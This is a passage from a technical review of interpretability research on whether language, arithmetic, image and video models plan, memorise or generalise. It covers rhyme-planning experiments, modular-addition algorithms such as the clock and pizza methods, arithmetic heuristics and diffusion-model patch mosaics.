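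### A smaller model writes "habit"

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes and makes sense, but they found no sign that it had planned the rhyme.

Nainani and colleagues' test for planning requires a feature that points to a later word. Suppressing that feature must change the next word and at least one other word before the later one, and remove the later word from the output. No group of features met these requirements for "habit". One group responded to sounds such as "et" and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before the model wrote the word. Nainani and colleagues concluded that the model probably improvised, combining cues from sound and meaning at the end of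 the line.

The same model met the test for planning on some programming tasks but not others, and sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next. In one task it had to sort pairs by their second element. A feature for the "1" that selects this element was active when the model wrote an earlier comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket without writing the "1".

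This result could reflect a plan, but it is weaker evidence of planning than the "rabbit" experiments. If the model closes the bracket instead of writing a comma, it has nowhere to put the "1", so any edit that prevents the comma could also remove the "1". Nainani and colleagues exclude outputs that become nonsensical, but an edit can also lead the model to write a different program or sentence that still makes sense.

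In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (September 2026) inserted features for rhyme words into four small models, the largest with 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-2B, inserting "around" at the line break made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which kept the poem's original "-out" rhyme. The edit strongly affected the next word without redirecting the rhyme.

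"Around" belongs to a different rhyme group, and steering could still look like a success if all endings in that group were counted. The count rose from 21 to 38, but some lines that began with "around" also ended with it or with a word like "found". When Jacopin excluded lines that contained the inserted word, the increase fell from 17 to zero.

Jacopin also used activation patching, which doesn't require choosing the right features, on Gemma-2-2B. He replaced the hidden state at the line break, at every layer, with one from a poem that was identical except for the word setting the rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines switched to the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the edit, a difference that could be chance. The experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%, so if this model plans its rhymes at the line break, it does so very rarely on poems of this kind.

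### "A" or "an"

A model can plan over distances much shorter than a line of poetry. Hanna and Ameisen asked Qwen-3 models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate the noun to choose the right article.

All the models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a", even where "an" was correct. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. In its attribution graphs, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article and activated other features that promote "an".

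The researchers set these features to zero to test whether the model used them, and "an" became less likely. When a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the usual choice and a model can produce it without planning.

The "accountant" features affected the article mostly through the features that determine which article to use. When Hanna and Ameisen prevented the "accountant" features from affecting other features, the effect on the article became much weaker. This makes it less likely that "accountant" promotes "an" simply because the two words often occur together.

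A model might also treat "an accountant" as one word, which would make planning unnecessary. To address this, the researchers had models continue the text "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The correct continuation is "is 1", where the number determines the verb. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". The largest model they studied in detail planned successfully here too, and it is less plausible that it treats "is 1 dog left" as a single word.

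### Little backward planning in couplets

On couplets, the same Qwen-3 models planned much less. Hanna and Ameisen's graphs suggest that the models write most of the second line without preparing for the rhyme. Features that mark the approaching end of a line then become active and direct attention back to the end of the previous line. The model retrieves the rhyme sound and uses it to choose the last word.

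Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models plan rhymes by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and inserting features from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%, so they met the condition for forward planning.

If the model had planned backward from the new rhyme, the earlier words in the edited line should also have prepared for it. The researchers removed the last word from the original and edited lines, then asked the model to complete each while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme equally often for both. Without steering, it completed the edited line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The edited words had therefore done little to prepare for the new ending.

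Some couplets did show planning over a few words. In the largest model, a feature for "night" could become active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers inserted such features into ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote whole phrases that led to the chosen word, and larger models did so more often.

### Where the studies disagree

The studies used different edits and different standards for planning. The table compares their results on couplets.

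| Study | Models | Did an edit at the line break change the rhyme? | Did earlier words prepare for the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | yes | yes |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | clearly in two sizes of Gemma | yes, to varying degrees |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | only in Gemma-3-27B | not tested |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14B | yes in larger models, editing the end of the first line | little evidence |
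| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | no plan found | no |
| Jacopin | four models, up to 2.6B | no | no sign of it |

Much of the disagreement about how common planning is comes from different definitions of a plan. Maar and colleagues count a successful edit to the model's internal state at the rhyme word as evidence of forward planning, while Ma and Rui treat the same effect as the model using the original word when it needs a rhyme. A model that improvises would also respond to that edit, so this result can't establish planning. The claim that all the models plan therefore depends on whether the models use earlier words to prepare for the ending.

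The two main tests of whether a model plans a rhyme differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues delete the first line, so only the remaining words can suggest a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen steer the model towards a new rhyme while it completes the line, and this steering may hide a small contribution from the words themselves. But Maar and colleagues' test could also detect shared subject matter. If lines ending in "night" tend to be about the night, a second line on the same subject will often suit the word "light", even if the model didn't prepare for a rhyme.

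Both sets of results could be right if most of these models plan only a few words ahead. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma-2-9B that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually influenced the next word only near the end of the second line. This is consistent with the model choosing a short phrase such as "in a golden light" shortly before writing it, and with the local planning that Hanna and Ameisen found.

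Model size probably explains some of the remaining differences. Maar and colleagues, Ma and Rui, and Hanna and Ameisen all found that signs of planning, or of information that planning could use, tended to be stronger in larger models. But size can't explain everything, because Llama-3.1-70B didn't use the line break and the smaller Gemma-3-27B did. Jacopin suggests that how researchers find features may also matter. That study chose features by the words they promote, which favours features that act immediately before a word, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced the causes of a finished line back to the line break.

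Among the open models, Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B are the best candidates for the kind of planning found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Maar and colleagues report that steering these two models at the line break and steering them at the rhyme word gave similar results on their planning measures. A stricter test would use Ma and Rui's pairs of lines that mean almost the same thing. Researchers could patch "fear" into the "fright" line at the line break and let the model write the second line. They could then delete the first line and the last word of the second, and check whether the remaining words still lead the model to a rhyme for "fear".

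## Arithmetic: stored answers, rules of thumb or a general procedure

Researchers disagree about what counts as planning a rhyme. Addition is easier to study, because they can write down each candidate process exactly and then look for it in the model.

The simplest version is addition modulo a prime number, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 = 2 because 9 is 2 more than 7.

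### A network that memorises first

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got the training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

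The network can't have recalled answers to sums it had never seen, so it must have learned a method. Nanda and colleagues worked out this method from the network's weights.

### Adding by rotation

The network places each number on a circle. Modulo $p$, the number $a$ gets the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the angle as its cosine and sine. It then finds the angle for $a+b$ with two identities from school trigonometry:

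$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 with $k=1$, so that each unit is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. The number 5 is at 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The number 4 is at 205.7°, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give

$$\cos w(a+b) = (-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) \approx -0.22$$

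$$\sin w(a+b) = (-0.97)(-0.90) + (-0.22)(-0.43) \approx 0.97$$

The angle with this cosine and sine is 102.9°, which is two sevenths of a turn, so the answer is 2.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. It does this on several circles with different frequencies and adds up the scores. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, three circles give:

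| Candidate answer | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The extra circles matter more when the modulus is larger. Modulo 113, a single circle with $k=1$ gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the answers next to it 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

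The best evidence for this explanation comes from changing the network's computation. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output scores, the network's error rose considerably. When they kept only those five, the error fell by 70%, because the parts they removed had been making the predictions slightly worse.

The rotation method is a general procedure for this task because the same computation handles every pair of numbers. But it works only for numbers that appeared in training, since the network would have no angle on its circles for any other number.

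*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same late generalisation and similar periodic features in an image generator that gives its answers as pictures.

### The method forms before the scores improve

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to look for them in copies of the network saved during training. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five frequencies contribute to its output, so it falls as the rotation method forms. Excluded loss is the error on the training sums when the five frequencies are removed. It should be much higher if the network relies on rotation, but should barely change if the network has memorised the sums, because memorised answers are spread over all frequencies.

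The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes through the data. Between 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network moved from memorised answers to rotation, but the ordinary error stayed flat on both training and unseen sums. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only in the last phase, between 9,400 and 14,000, when the network lost most of its memorised answers.

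After 9,000 passes, the network already contained most of a general procedure, but the memorised answers were obscuring it, so it still failed on unseen sums. A tester using a behavioural test at that point would reasonably have concluded that the network had only memorised answers.

Nanda and colleagues think the network changed methods because of weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training. Rotation needs smaller weights than a table of memorised sums. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or something similar. The delay before they generalised disappeared when there was enough training data.

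The two measures need the final network's frequencies, so they can't show in advance that a network is about to generalise. Inspection also depends on looking for the right pattern. Networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that they turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, $2 = 3^2$ and $6 = 3^3$, so

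$$2 \times 6 = 3^{2+3} = 3^5 = 5$$

Arranging the numbers by their exponents reduces the mixture to a few clean frequencies. The early Othello probes failed for a similar reason. They were trained to detect black and white pieces, but the model represented the pieces as "mine" and "yours".

### The clock and the pizza

Networks that always give the same answers can still add in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two networks that add modulo 59. One had normal attention, and the other had fixed attention that always gave both numbers equal weight. Both placed the numbers on circles and could reach perfect accuracy.

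Zhong and colleagues call the rotation method the clock. It has to multiply the cosines and sines of the two numbers, which normal attention makes possible. The network with fixed attention can't easily multiply, so it takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a clock face, the point halfway between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, as does the point halfway between 1 and 5, though it is closer to the centre. The point halfway between 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9. All three pairs add up to 6 o'clock, and their halfway points all lie on the line through 3 and 9. To find the sum, the network therefore only has to identify which line, or slice of the pizza, contains the halfway point.

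This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 12 and 6 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 1 and 7, although the two sums are different. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite. The network handles this by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not on another.

The two methods give the candidate answers different scores:

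$$\text{clock: } \cos w(a+b-c) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor makes a pizza network give the right answer a lower score when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues measured this effect on a scale from 0, where the score for the right answer depends only on the difference between the numbers, to 1, where the difference has no effect. The network with fixed attention was at 0.17 on this scale and the other at 0.85.

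A second measure compares how the output responds to small changes in each number's position. In the pizza method the two responses are the same, because the network uses only the average. The similarity between the responses was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the other.

Zhong and colleagues also removed all but one circle from the network with fixed attention. Its accuracy fell to 33% overall, and to zero for pairs of numbers with certain differences between them, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91%, while the other network got every sum right.

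The first measure needs only the network's output scores, so someone who can see those scores may be able to tell two networks apart even if they always give the same answer.

Many networks fitted neither description. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, some networks seemed to use the clock method on some circles and the pizza method on others. All of their one-layer networks solved the task, but only about a third arranged the numbers in circles.

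### Two algorithms or one?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They re-examined the two original networks and found halfway points in the first layer after attention in both, including the supposed clock. They then trained 703 networks of each design and found nearly the same patterns in both. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in such networks.

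They also found that neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures always separates the two designs. But their own statistics show a strong average difference on the second measure, so the designs are not identical.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in all the sets. For example, suppose the answer to a sum modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 meets both conditions among the numbers from 0 to 90. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be factored like this, so the networks use sets of numbers that are approximately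 equivalent.

McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a network in the same order but store their data differently. On this view, whether two models use the same process depends on how detailed the description is. At the more abstract level, both are general procedures rather than tables of answers. The difference between them still matters for predicting which sums a damaged model will get wrong.

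### Many narrow rules in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Their training data probably contain nearly all of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so correct answers to these sums give little evidence about which process the model used.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to find which parts of four models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3) matter for problems such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator together, and MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

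Most of these units seemed to follow narrow rules. One was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made all the numbers in that range more likely. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important units to a rule, such as "the first number is even" or "the answer is in this range".

Several such rules together can pick out one number. Suppose that, for 226 − 68, one rule promotes answers from 150 to 180, a second promotes answers from 140 to 165, and a third promotes answers ending in 8 when the two numbers in the problem end in 6 and 8. Only 158 fits all three rules, and it is the correct answer.

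Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching off every unit that followed a particular rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the rule covers, and by less on other problems. Switching off units from several of the rules that apply to one problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of units from rules that don't apply. The researchers describe the process as a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between memorising and using an algorithm.

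The problems the model got wrong had more relevant units on average than those it got right, although the researchers had expected that it might fail on problems covered by too few rules. On the problems it got wrong, the units pushed slightly less strongly towards the correct answer.

In Pythia, the rules built up gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced another method. This looks different from the sudden change in the small networks. But the earliest saved version of Pythia in the study was already good at arithmetic, so the study would have missed any earlier period of memorising.

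### Waves in the same models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B add using the clock method. This seems to contradict the previous conclusion.

In these models, the hidden state for a number $a$ between 0 and 99 closely follows a formula with nine parts. One part is $a$ itself, which places the number on a line. The rest are a cosine and a sine for each of four circles:

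$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this representation a helix because that is the shape traced by going round a circle while moving along a line. Numbers go once round the $T=10$ circle every ten steps, so a number's position on it gives the last digit.

They used activation patching to check that the models use the helix. In GPT-J, inserting a number's hidden state as calculated from the formula had 86% of the effect of inserting the real one. Inserting a version built from nine parts chosen by a standard statistical method, without the formula, had 73% of the effect.

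Adding 36 and 59 on two of the circles shows how the method could work:

| Circle | 36 | 59 | Sum of the angles | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T=10$ | 216° | 324° | 540° − 360° = 180° | ends in 5 |
| $T=100$ | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the second circle, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. A noisy reading of that circle still gives the approximate value, and the first circle, where neighbouring numbers are 36° apart, then gives the last digit.

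In GPT-J, attention heads in roughly layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity of the most important units with combinations of waves, which preserved about 75% of the performance.

But they couldn't find the step that combines the two helices. They suspect it uses trigonometric identities, but have no direct evidence. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models, and they accept that the clock may be one of several methods a model uses. On other tasks, such as dividing by 5, the helix explained less than the standard statistical method.

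### A rough estimate and a last digit

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues traced 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. On the path for size, a feature for adding something near 57 led to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for sums near 92. On the other path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to one for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (The model's own account of how it added the numbers, discussed earlier, described neither path.)

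The feature that combines 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, but the model also uses it well outside plain sums. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where an interval of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

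The model uses recall within a more general process. It stores the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, and applies it wherever the text requires that addition.

### Do these findings conflict?

The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Both open-model studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and the same unit can fit both descriptions. If its activity is a wave that peaks whenever $a+b$ ends in 5, it can be described as the rule "the sum ends in 5" or as part of a rotation. Claude's two paths also resemble the two circles in the table above. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such waves, but consider them only part of the process.

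Some rules are hard to describe as waves. A wave with a period of 100 that peaks between 150 and 180 also peaks between 50 and 80, so a unit that responds only to the higher range must also depend on something else, perhaps the number's position on the line. Other rules may also account for the quarter of GPT-J's performance that the fitted waves did not preserve.

A more important disagreement is about how the models combine the two numbers. Rotation uses one formula for every pair, while a table of last digits, such as the one in Claude, needs 100 entries, or 55 if the order doesn't matter. Researchers could test which method a model uses by training it on text that contains no additions of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. A model that rotates should still get those sums right, while one that uses a table would lack the entry. The small networks passed a test of this kind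 by solving sums missing from their training data, but none of these language-model studies includes one.

All three studies cover short sums and models from 2024 or earlier. The open models read each of these numbers as a single token, so they never had to carry from one digit to the next. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B receives each digit separately, so it must do something more. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

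### Removing the weights that few inputs use

Other researchers have tried to separate recall from general computation across a whole model. One approach uses curvature, which is how quickly the error rises as the weights move in a particular direction. The Hessian in the formula for influence functions records this curvature.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) ranks directions in the weights by their average curvature over many texts. Suppose that changing one direction adds 1 unit of error to each of 1,000 passages, while changing another adds 100 units to a single memorised passage and nothing to the rest. The second direction matters more for that passage, but its average is only 0.1, compared with 1 for the first. Removing the directions with the lowest averages should therefore remove memorised passages and leave widely used processes intact.

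The edited models recited much less memorised text. They could still reason logically and answer questions about a passage in the prompt, but they became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a passage.

One example shows both the recall and the number problems. Given a list of numbers rising in tens, the original model continued correctly to 197, then restarted with 008, 018, 028 and 038. The edited model also reached 197 and 008, but continued with 019, 029 and 039, and later jumped from 059 to 071. It followed the general pattern but got the exact numbers wrong.

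The result suggests that arithmetic relies on specialised parts of the model, which could hold a table, a set of narrow rules or a general procedure. It doesn't show that the models had memorised their sums, because average curvature depends on how many inputs use a direction, and most text contains no arithmetic. Even a rotation method that worked for every pair of numbers would have low average curvature, because the model would use it only for sums.

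Researchers can also measure curvature over a model's inputs instead of its weights. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that this measure can show that an image generator as a whole is memorising, but not exactly when it started, because one of the signals appears only once memorisation is already high. The measure also doesn't show how many copies of a particular example were in the training data.

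### Layers for recall and layers for reasoning

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) looked for separate layers and attention heads for recall and reasoning, using language puzzles and models from the Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Early and middle layers mainly supported recall, and deeper ones mainly supported reasoning over several steps. Disabling the parts identified with recall reduced factual accuracy by up to 15% and left reasoning intact, and disabling those identified with reasoning had a similar effect on multi-step problems.

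Since each kind of damage affected one ability much more than the other, the two must depend on partly different components. But recall fell by at most 15%, so either the models have other routes to the same facts or the method found only some of the components. *Reason to Rote*, discussed in the first section, found heavy overlap between memorised answers and proper solutions when both belonged to the same task.

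Identifying the process a model uses requires more than knowing which layers are involved. In Llama 3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer to a sum only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. The units they found there looked like a collection of memorised rules, although a test based on depth alone would have classed the process as reasoning.

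## Image and video generators: how they produce scenes absent from training

Some image generators, like the small addition networks, are simple enough that researchers can write down a candidate process exactly. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) derived a formula that predicts each pixel of the new image a network will produce.

### Learning to remove noise

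Most image and video generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add varying amounts of random noise to many training images and have the network estimate each original from its noisy version. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, using the network's estimates. In the version that Kamb and Ganguli mainly study, the starting noise completely determines the final image.

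The best possible estimate is an average of all the training images $x_i$, weighted by how likely each one is to be the source of the noisy image $y$. If $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and we ignore a rescaling step, the estimate is

$$\hat{x}(y) = \sum_i w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|y-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

Suppose there are two training images, one black and one white, and the squared distance from $y$ to the black image is 1 less than the squared distance to the white one. At $\sigma = 1$ the black image gets 62% of the weight. At $\sigma = 0.5$ it gets 88%, and at $\sigma = 0.2$ more than 99.999%. Each step also moves $y$ closer to the black image, which increases that image's weight, so the process ends at a training image.

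A diffusion model that fit its training objective perfectly could only reproduce its training images. A model that generates new images must therefore have missed that optimum, but this error alone doesn't explain why the new images make sense.

### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli's explanation starts from the design of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. This has two consequences. The estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch around it (locality), and the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears (equivariance). They worked out the best possible estimate under each restriction:

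| Restriction on the network | What it can generate |
|---|---|
| None | training images |
| Equivariance | training images, possibly shifted |
| Locality | mosaics of training patches, each in its original position |
| Both | mosaics of training patches in any position |

With both restrictions, the formula has the same form as before, but it compares patches instead of whole images:

$$\hat{x}(p) = \sum_q w_q\,q_0, \qquad w_q \propto e^{-\|y_p-q\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

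Here $y_p$ is the noisy patch around pixel $p$, $q$ runs over every patch in the training set, and $q_0$ is the pixel at the centre of $q$. As the noise decreases, one patch gets nearly all the weight. In the finished image, each pixel matches the centre of the training patch that most resembles the pixel's surroundings. Distant pixels can match patches from different training images.

Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of one black and one white image and a network limited to patches of three by three pixels. There are only two distinct training patches, one all black and one all white. If black is 0 and white is 1, a patch with six black and three white pixels has a squared distance of 3 from the black patch and 6 from the white one. The black patch is closer, so the centre pixel must be black. In a finished image, every pixel therefore has the majority colour of the patch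 centred on it.

Stripes two pixels wide satisfy this rule because each pixel shares its colour with five of its eight neighbours, but a single black pixel on a white background breaks it. An image 32 pixels wide whose edges wrap round can hold about 4.9 million arrangements of vertical stripes at least two pixels wide, and the rule allows other patterns too. A perfectly trained network without the restrictions would generate only two images.

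### Predicting images one at a time

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on two kinds of convolutional network. At each step, a ResNet's estimate for a pixel could depend on a patch of at most 17 by 17 pixels, while a UNet could use the whole image. For each network, they ran the formula and the network on the same 100 noise samples and compared the resulting images. The table shows the median $r^2$, where 1 is a perfect match. The figures in brackets are for the unrestricted formula, which can only reproduce training images.

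| Training images | ResNet | UNet |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 (0.61) | 0.89 (0.70) |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.94 (0.68) | 0.93 (0.80) |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | 0.95 (0.42) | 0.90 (0.41) |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 (0.47) | 0.90 (0.55) |

The results for animals and vehicles are especially strong evidence for the mosaic theory, because the formula that only reproduces training images did much worse on them. For clothing, that formula reached 0.80 with the UNet, so the 0.93 is weaker evidence.

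The predictions depend on the trained networks as well as the training data, because Kamb and Ganguli estimated the patch size at each step from the networks. The patches started large and shrank to three by three pixels. They also allowed for the edges of the image, which give a network some information about position. For the UNet trained on faces, the version that keeps patches in their original positions matched best, presumably because eyes and mouths nearly always appear in the same places.

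The formula also predicted mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the late steps, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so whether a leg forms in one place doesn't depend on how many have formed elsewhere.

Many image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of an image affect each other. For a UNet with attention, trained on the animals and vehicles, the formula's median $r^2$ was only 0.77, but still well above the 0.48 for reproducing training images. The network often seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a more coherent object. Kamb and Ganguli don't have a formula for how attention does this.

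### Does locality come from the network or the data?

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that networks rely on nearby pixels because of patterns in the images, not the convolutional design. They studied the best linear denoiser, which estimates each pixel as a weighted sum of all the noisy pixels. Nothing in its design favours nearby pixels, but it relies on them in a similar way.

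A second pixel helps in estimating a noisy pixel when the true values of the two are correlated. Suppose the true values and the noise all have a variance of 1. If the true values have a correlation of 0.9, the best linear estimate of the first pixel gives its own noisy value a weight of 0.37 and the second pixel's a weight of 0.28. If they are uncorrelated, the weights are 0.5 and 0. In most photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones much less so. In portraits, however, the two eyes usually look alike, and networks trained on portraits do use such distant pixels. When the researchers added a faint W-shaped correlation to the training images, the network learned to use pixels in that shape.

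*Locality in Image Diffusion Models* also reports that this linear denoiser matched a UNet's estimates better than earlier formulas did. The closest match came from Kamb and Ganguli's formula with locality calculated from the data. The mosaic theory may therefore be right about how patches combine even if it is wrong about why networks use patches.

Other research suggests that the data matter more than the network's design. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2025) found a similar preference for local information in networks of various designs. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) discusses models that generate very similar images even though they share no training images. This similarity doesn't rule out mosaics, because two large sets of photographs will contain many nearly identical patches.

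Levine and Weiss (2026) argue in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* that neither locality nor the data can fully explain the new images. They trained variants of a UNet on the same 1,000 faces and started them from the same noise. The standard version generated new, fairly realistic faces. A version with one more stage that shrinks the image, which lets each pixel's estimate draw on a larger area, produced mostly copies of training images, and a version with one fewer stage produced badly distorted faces.

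All these networks had the same data, so the data alone can't explain the differences. Levine and Weiss also made the standard network narrower, which blurred its images. Locality alone can't explain the blurring, because each estimate could still draw on an area of the same size. In another experiment, they used simple networks with no built-in locality. With 1,000 units in the hidden layer, the network copied its training images, but with 500 or 100 it generated new, less detailed ones. A network can therefore avoid copying without being local. But copying is unusually easy with only 1,000 training images, so these changes may have less effect in models trained on millions.

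Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, agree that it is unclear how the proposed causes interact, and suggest studying what a diffusion model learns before it starts to memorise. A diffusion model can generate new images at first and only copies once it has fully memorised its training set, whereas the small addition networks memorised first.

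Researchers are also extending this work to larger generators. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes restricting attention to nearby patches in existing models, including Stable Diffusion 3, without retraining the models. Information can still travel beyond those patches over several layers, so the restricted models are only approximately local.

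### Moving balls outside the training range

For video, the best evidence comes from behavioural tests in which researchers control all the training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos of simple shapes. Separate sets showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling in a curve. The models received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest.

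A general procedure for the first task would simply move the ball as far in each frame as in the previous one, whatever its speed. The training videos used speeds from 1 to 4. On new videos within the training ranges of speed and size, the largest model tested on all three tasks had an average speed error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring speeds in the correct videos. Outside those ranges, its error was 0.427, about 36 times as large.

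More data didn't reliably help. A medium-sized model's error outside the range fell from 0.433 with 30,000 training videos to 0.328 with 300,000, then rose to 0.358 with 3 million. Stable Video Diffusion, which had already learned from ordinary videos, had a higher error outside the range after further training on the same task, at 0.908, compared with 0.051 inside it.

Kang and colleagues left some combinations of speeds out of the training data for collisions. The models did well when the training data surrounded the missing combinations, but made large errors beyond the edge of the data.

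The models were much better at recombining familiar objects. Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which objects fall and hit each other. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, and the researchers kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. Human judges found 67% of the test videos physically implausible when the model had trained on six combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The number of training videos also rose, so greater variety may not explain all of the improvement.

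### Which training case does the model copy?

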